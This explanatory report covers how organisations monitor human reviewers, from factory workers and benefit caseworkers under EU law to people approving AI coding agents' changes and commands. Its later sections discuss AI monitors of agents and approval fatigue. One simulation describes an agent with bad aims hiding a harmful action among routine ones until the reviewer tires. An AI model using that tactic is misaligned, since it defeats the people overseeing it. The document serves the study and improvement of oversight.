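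Workers fitting protective covers to circuit boards were officially supposed to handle the labels and covers one at a time. Instead, they labelled the covers in batches, which one student reckoned was at least four times as fast. They cut the fingertips off their gloves for fiddly jobs. They put two people at stations that were meant to have one under the rules, and sent the extra people away when visitors came. One worker wrote 240 on the production board every hour, apparently without counting.

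The workers earned a flat rate for each shift, so these tricks didn't raise their pay. They told the students that explaining an improvement to managers was more trouble than hiding it. Managers wanted data that the workers didn't have, and tended to blame any problem on the departure from the rules.

Bernstein then had curtains put around two production lines, chosen at random, and left them up for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so he could compare four curtained crews with 28 others. Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 defect-free devices an hour to 240, or about 11%, while output on the others stayed between 218 and 219.

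Workers who know they are in an experiment sometimes try harder. Bernstein thinks this is unlikely to explain the rise in output, because output also rose on the night shift, whose workers believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. But the crews swapped shifts about once a month, so that belief may not have lasted. With only two curtained lines, some other difference between the lines could also have contributed.

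Behind the curtain, workers learned each other's jobs and moved around to clear bottlenecks. They had the English error messages on their computers translated so they could fix simple faults without waiting for an engineer. They tried 16 new ideas in the first week. They also moved the production board outside the curtain and kept writing smooth hourly figures on it for passers-by. They put the true count on screens inside.

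Managers could still see that true count. The factory's software recorded each line's output and quality throughout, so the curtain hid only how people worked. A benefits office could give its caseworkers similar privacy if it had a good measure of their results, such as catch rates from planted errors and blind second reviews. The office might then not need to know which files they opened or in what order, and caseworkers could try out better ways of checking without looking odd in the log. Without such a measure, privacy would protect caseworkers who neglected their reviews as much as those who found better ways to do them.

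Some private shortcuts are also dangerous. The FAA calls a shortcut "false expertise" when it rests on a mistaken idea of what is safe. A caseworker who has stopped opening payslips because the AI's summary has always matched them may sincerely think she has become more efficient.

### Persistent neglect

If a bad result has no consequences, some reviewers will stop checking. At the fundraising company, some employees logged more false pledges within a week after the company stopped reporting them. LOSA gives airlines no way to deal with a pilot who is routinely careless. The observer can speak up if the flight is in serious and immediate danger, but does not record who was flying, so airlines still need line checks.

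In *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018) strongly favour abandoning grades, but they also want a process for dealing with doctors who put patients at risk, for instance because of substance abuse, illness or fading knowledge. Complaints, colleagues' concerns or an excess of bad outcomes would trigger this process. They insist on keeping it completely separate from peer learning, because people who expect to be judged stop being open about their mistakes.

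An employer can also reserve penalties for results that bad luck can't plausibly explain. Suppose each caseworker gets 20 planted errors, and ordinary caseworkers catch 90% of them while one neglectful colleague catches half.

| Office investigates anyone who misses at least | Chance that it investigates an ordinary caseworker | Chance that it investigates the neglectful one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 13% | 99.9% |
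| 8 of 20 | 0.04% | 87% |

With the lower threshold, about one ordinary caseworker in eight would face an investigation each time, and everyone would have good reason to learn to spot the planted errors. The higher threshold would still expose most serious neglect while giving ordinary caseworkers little to fear. It is also less likely to cause the resentment that petty controls can provoke. But it would miss someone whose catch rate had slipped from 90% to 80%, though that person probably needs help more than punishment.

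### What European law allows

Rules that reward evidence of review encourage employers to record more about their reviewers, but other laws in the European Union limit what they can record. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly everything in a named reviewer's log. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting this data, such as a legitimate interest or, for a public body, a public task. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because workers can't easily refuse their employer. The employer must also tell reviewers what it collects and why, and collect no more than it needs. Systematic monitoring usually also requires a written risk assessment beforehand. Countries can add stricter rules for workplaces. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technology that monitors staff.

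The GDPR also restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. An employer that collects review logs to improve training can't simply use them as evidence for a dismissal, which gives some legal backing to a promise not to penalize reviewers for bad scores. Under the duty to inform people, an office can hide which claims are tests, but it would find it hard to justify never telling caseworkers that it tests them.

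Scoring reviewers individually could also bring an employer under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's score could count as one if her manager always dismisses whoever scores lowest. She could then ask for meaningful information about how the software calculated her score, so the employer would have difficulty justifying secret weights.

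The Platform Work Directive is stricter, but it covers only people who work through digital labour platforms. That could include freelancers who check AI outputs online, but not a benefits office's own employees. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms have to tell workers what they monitor. If software makes or supports decisions about workers, platforms also have to disclose the main factors and their relative importance. Keeping the weights secret would break that rule, but making a random choice might not if the platform explained it in advance. A human has to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

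The directive also requires platforms to have people oversee their automated decisions about workers. It protects those overseers from being fired or disciplined for doing that job, which includes overriding the software, so a platform that punished them for a high override rate could be breaking the law.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers software meant to infer boredom or frustration from a reviewer's face. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban doesn't apply to systems that detect drowsy drivers.

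Whether gaze tracking falls under the ban depends on what the software infers. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban does not cover tracking where students look during an online exam, but it does cover using emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. Similarly, software that records whether a caseworker looked at the payslip is probably outside the ban, but software that rates how engaged she seems may well be covered.

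Even where gaze tracking is permitted, the GDPR requires it to be necessary and proportionate. It records someone's eyes all day and may reveal a health condition. If an employer could learn more, with less intrusion, by planting errors for reviewers to catch, it will have trouble justifying the camera. The Platform Work Directive also bars platforms' automated systems from processing any data on a worker's emotional or psychological state.

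The AI Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. Once the duties for those systems apply, an employer that uses AI to score its reviewers will have to assign someone to oversee that AI as well.

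## A monitoring scheme for people who review AI agents

Software engineers reviewed each other's work long before AI agents wrote code. One engineer proposes a change, and a colleague reads it and either asks for corrections or approves it. An approved change then *merges* into the product. Agents now write many of these changes, and many companies still want a person to approve them.

### More changes for each reviewer

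In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the work of 802 developers there. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had about doubled.

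People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and reviewers wrote comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers checked 84% of changes, up from about 19%. A typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

A manager who counted reviews would have seen reviewers doing more. Some of the silent approvals probably followed a careful reading, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but engineers can only undo a flawed change once somebody has noticed the flaw. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so the reviewing load may have grown faster there than elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, people still formally reviewed about 80% of changes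 that showed no sign of AI use.

Some reviewers say they are checking less carefully. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational in July and August. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 41% said that at least half the time they felt pressure to review faster. Far more developers said these problems had grown since AI began writing code than said they had shrunk. One developer said that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said they had to merge three changes a week to get a good performance review.

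Developers who used AI to help them review did not find it easier to keep up. The help may still be useful, since people with the most to review may be the most likely to use it. The survey's response rate was also only 9%, and developers with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

### Approving commands out of habit

People who work with coding agents also make many smaller decisions. An agent may ask permission before it runs a command or edits a file, which can mean dozens of requests in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people facing so many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably safe, as Anthropic points out, so this rate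 doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

A test with dangerous commands is more revealing. The blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% and did not get worse over time. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used the comparison to justify making the classifier, rather than manual approval, the default on most plans.

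Fatigue explains only part of this failure. The testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even when fresh, so rest breaks alone would not have made them good reviewers. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have read them properly. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. People may read a plan more carefully than a single command, but plans may also deserve rejection more often.

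For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. The paper warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Employers should be equally cautious about treating them as evidence that someone reviewed the work.

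Asking people to review fewer actions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first wrote rules for which kinds of action the agent could always take, could never take or had to ask about. These rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9.

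The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. They had mostly chosen "ask", and people had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Eighteen actions are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about long shifts. But it suggests that a reviewer who gets fewer requests also needs a clear idea of what to refuse.

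### What AI companies report about their reviewers

Inside the leading AI companies, other AI systems do most of the monitoring of agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

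Outside testers have planted failures to see what the AI monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who investigate those monitors' warnings. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. No company seems to have published such a test since. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands comes closest, but it measured how people answered an agent's requests, not how investigators handled warnings.

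The Apollo report proposes two measures that governments could ask for. One is the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. The other is the time from an agent's action to a person's fix. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that reported only the time until a person began looking would show a response within 18 minutes and leave out the hours that the agent kept running.

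Reviewers can shorten the second measure by dismissing warnings quickly, so it is safe only alongside the first. It could still reveal an overloaded team. If an incident produced 5,000 warnings and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies also track how researchers divide their time and review how well past oversight worked. They rate these reviews among their most laborious proposals, so companies are likely to start with measures that are easier to collect.

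In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose tracking reviewers for signs of fatigue. These signs include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, a falling override rate, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They would also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance, and that the measures may stop working once they become targets.

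A team can partly distinguish reviewer fatigue from improvement in the agent by having software randomize the order of each day's changes. Morning and afternoon changes will then be about equally good on average, so if reviewers reject fewer in the afternoon, the agent's quality is unlikely to be the reason. This works only while nobody rewards or punishes reviewers for the difference, since anyone who knew about the comparison could delay some rejections until the afternoon.

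### Setting the workload first

Nobody has tested the scheme below. It is derived from the evidence on other monitored workers, and all its inputs except the working hours are invented.

Suppose ten reviewers share 1,000 changes a week, all written by AI agents. Fifty of the changes (5%) contain a serious flaw, and the reviewers stop 30 of those (60%) and approve the other 20. The team knows how many changes it reviews, but not how many are flawed or how many of the flawed ones it catches.

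The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported spending 6–10 hours a week on review. At ten hours each, the team has 100 hours, or six minutes for each change. On the same kind of curve as in the caseworker example, the chance of missing a flaw after t minutes is

0.4^(t/6).

Spending 15 minutes on a change would cut that chance from 40% to about 10%. Doing so for every change would take 250 hours, two and a half times what the reviewers have. A dashboard can't add those hours, so a low score in this team would reflect its manager's staffing more than its reviewers.

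The manager could instead have people review only the 400 riskiest changes, for 15 minutes each, and leave the rest to automated checks. This would also take 100 hours. If the 400 include 45 of the 50 flawed changes, the reviewers catch about 40, and ten get through instead of 20. But if the sorting is no better than chance, the 400 include only 20 flawed changes, and about 32 get through unless the automated checks stop some of them. The plan beats reviewing everything only if the 400 include at least two-thirds of the flawed changes.

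Sending more actions to reviewers can let more dangerous ones through if the reviewers tire. In a simulation in Turan (2026), *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 50 actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When this reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 22% when an automated guard sent on only 72% of the actions. The fatigue curve is assumed, so the simulation supports limiting how many actions a reviewer checks but doesn't show where to set the limit.

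The limit also matters for security. An attacker, or an agent with bad aims, could hide one harmful action among many routine ones and wait for the reviewer to tire. In Turan's simulation, this attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions when the guard sent most of them to a reviewer who began to tire after 25.

The manager has to settle all this before measuring anything, because the catch rate when reviewers spend six minutes on a change doesn't predict the rate when they spend 15. The manager should also drop targets for merged changes, since they reward reviewers for approving and lead authors to press for approval. He et al. advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan coding, and to decide in advance which changes may merge without a person's approval.

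### What the checks would find in a week

Suppose the team can't yet sort its changes well, so it keeps reviewing all 1,000. Each week it also has 50 random changes reviewed again, blind, and plants 20 flawed changes of its own.

On average, 2.5 of the 50 changes will be flawed, and the first reviewers will have missed one of these. Even if the second reviewers spend 15 minutes on each change and catch 90% of flaws, there is about a 40% chance that they will find nothing the first reviewers missed, so a week with no such findings is little evidence of good reviewing.

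The planted flaws give a usable estimate much sooner. The standard error of a catch rate p measured on n seeds is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

| Seeds | Standard error if the true catch rate is 60% |
|---|---|
| 20 (the team, one week) | 11 points |
| 80 (the team, four weeks) | 5.5 points |
| 8 (one reviewer, four weeks) | 17 points |

Matching the precision of one week of seeds would take about nine weeks of second reviews. The second reviews are still worth having because they cover the agents' own flaws.

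Even the team's measured catch rate is imprecise. It would have to fall by about 15 points from one four-week period to the next before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a fall from 60% to 50% could easily be due to chance.

The individual scores are too imprecise to rank reviewers. If all ten reviewers were equally good, the best and worst scores after four weeks would typically differ by about 50 percentage points, such as seven catches out of eight and three out of eight. Each reviewer gets two seeds a week, so the scheme would need 40 weeks to measure one person as precisely as it measures the team in four, and by then the agents would probably be making different mistakes.

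Monitoring code review requires extra precautions. The software must make it impossible to merge a planted flaw and stop other agents from copying the flawed code in the meantime. Second reviewers need a copy of each change without earlier comments, because the usual page shows the first reviewer's comments and any left by an AI reviewer.

The team also needs to agree on what counts as a serious flaw. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the simulated reviewers agreed only moderately on which of the 125 actions were dangerous. With code, unlike benefit claims, an engineer can often settle an argument by writing a test that makes the program fail, which doesn't depend on either reviewer's opinion.

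If an AI reviewer sees the changes first, people should get mainly the seeded flaws it misses. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 80% of flaws and people working alone catch 60%. If their misses were unrelated, 8% of flaws would get past both. But the flaws the AI misses may also be harder for people. If people catch only 30% of those, 14% of all flaws get past both, and a team would not discover this if it tested people only on flaws the AI catches.

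### Signals, adaptations and costs

The hours in the table assume that a planted flaw takes an hour to make and a written reason takes three minutes. Someone outside the team should make the planted flaws, but that person has to be about as skilled as the reviewers, so an hour of their time costs as much as an hour of a reviewer's.

| Signal | Likely adaptation | Cross-check | Reviewer hours a week |
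|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Leave changes open | Compare the total with the hours worked | None |
| Files and tests opened | Open them all and read none | Catch rate on seeds that only those files reveal | None |
| Override rate | Reject harmless changes or ask for trivial edits | Include rejected changes in the second review | None |
| Written reasons for a random 100 changes | Let a chatbot write them | Compare them with what the second reviewer found | 5 |
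| 20 seeded flaws | Learn to recognise them | Reward reviewers for reporting the ones they recognise, and compare results with the second reviews | 22 |
| 50 blind second reviews | Skim, or rely on the same AI as the first reviewer | Put some seeds in the second reviewers' queue | 12.5 |

The total is 39.5 hours. If the manager took this time out of the team's 100 hours, reviewers would have about 3.6 minutes for each change. On the same curve, their catch rate would fall to 43%, so about 29 flawed changes would get past them each week instead of 20. The second reviews would catch only about one of those. The scheme would then measure the team's reviewing quite well but make it considerably worse, so its hours have to be added to the 100.

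A team that can't spare 40 extra hours could drop the written reasons first, unless the law requires them. It could also have a language model draft the seeds. If that cut the work on each seed to 15 minutes, the scheme would take under 20 hours without written reasons. Stopping the seeds would save the most time, but the team would have only about one missed flaw a week to learn from.

The team also needs to track false alarms, where reviewers reject changes that have no serious flaws. Suppose reviewers reject 80 changes a week, 30 with serious flaws and 50 without. A random sample of 50 changes would include only about four of the rejected ones, so the team would need months of second reviews to learn how often it rejects good work. Complaints will probably reveal the problem sooner when the changes come from people who understand the code, but an agent may simply rewrite a sound change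 to satisfy the reviewer.

Reviewers should know that some flaws are planted. A reviewer who misses one can see the explanation straight away, while managers see only the team's monthly figures. For the few changes that could do the most harm, the company could add an oral comprehension audit.

The threshold for investigating persistent neglect has to reflect how many flaws the team's reviewers normally catch. The earlier threshold of eight misses in 20 seeds would flag 58% of ordinary reviewers here, because they catch only 60% of flaws. A threshold of 15 misses would flag only about one ordinary reviewer in 600, but would almost certainly flag someone who catches just 10% of flaws. At two seeds a week, though, 20 seeds take ten weeks, so a manager who already has good reason to worry should re-review the person's recent approvals instead of waiting.

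A larger company could test whether any of this improves reviewing. It might plant flaws in the work given to 100 reviewers and show a randomly chosen half of them a dashboard of their own review times and override rates. With two planted flaws per reviewer per week, it would have 400 results per group after four weeks, enough to detect a difference in catch rate of about seven percentage points. It should run the comparison for several months, because reviewers may need that long to learn which habits improve their dashboard figures.
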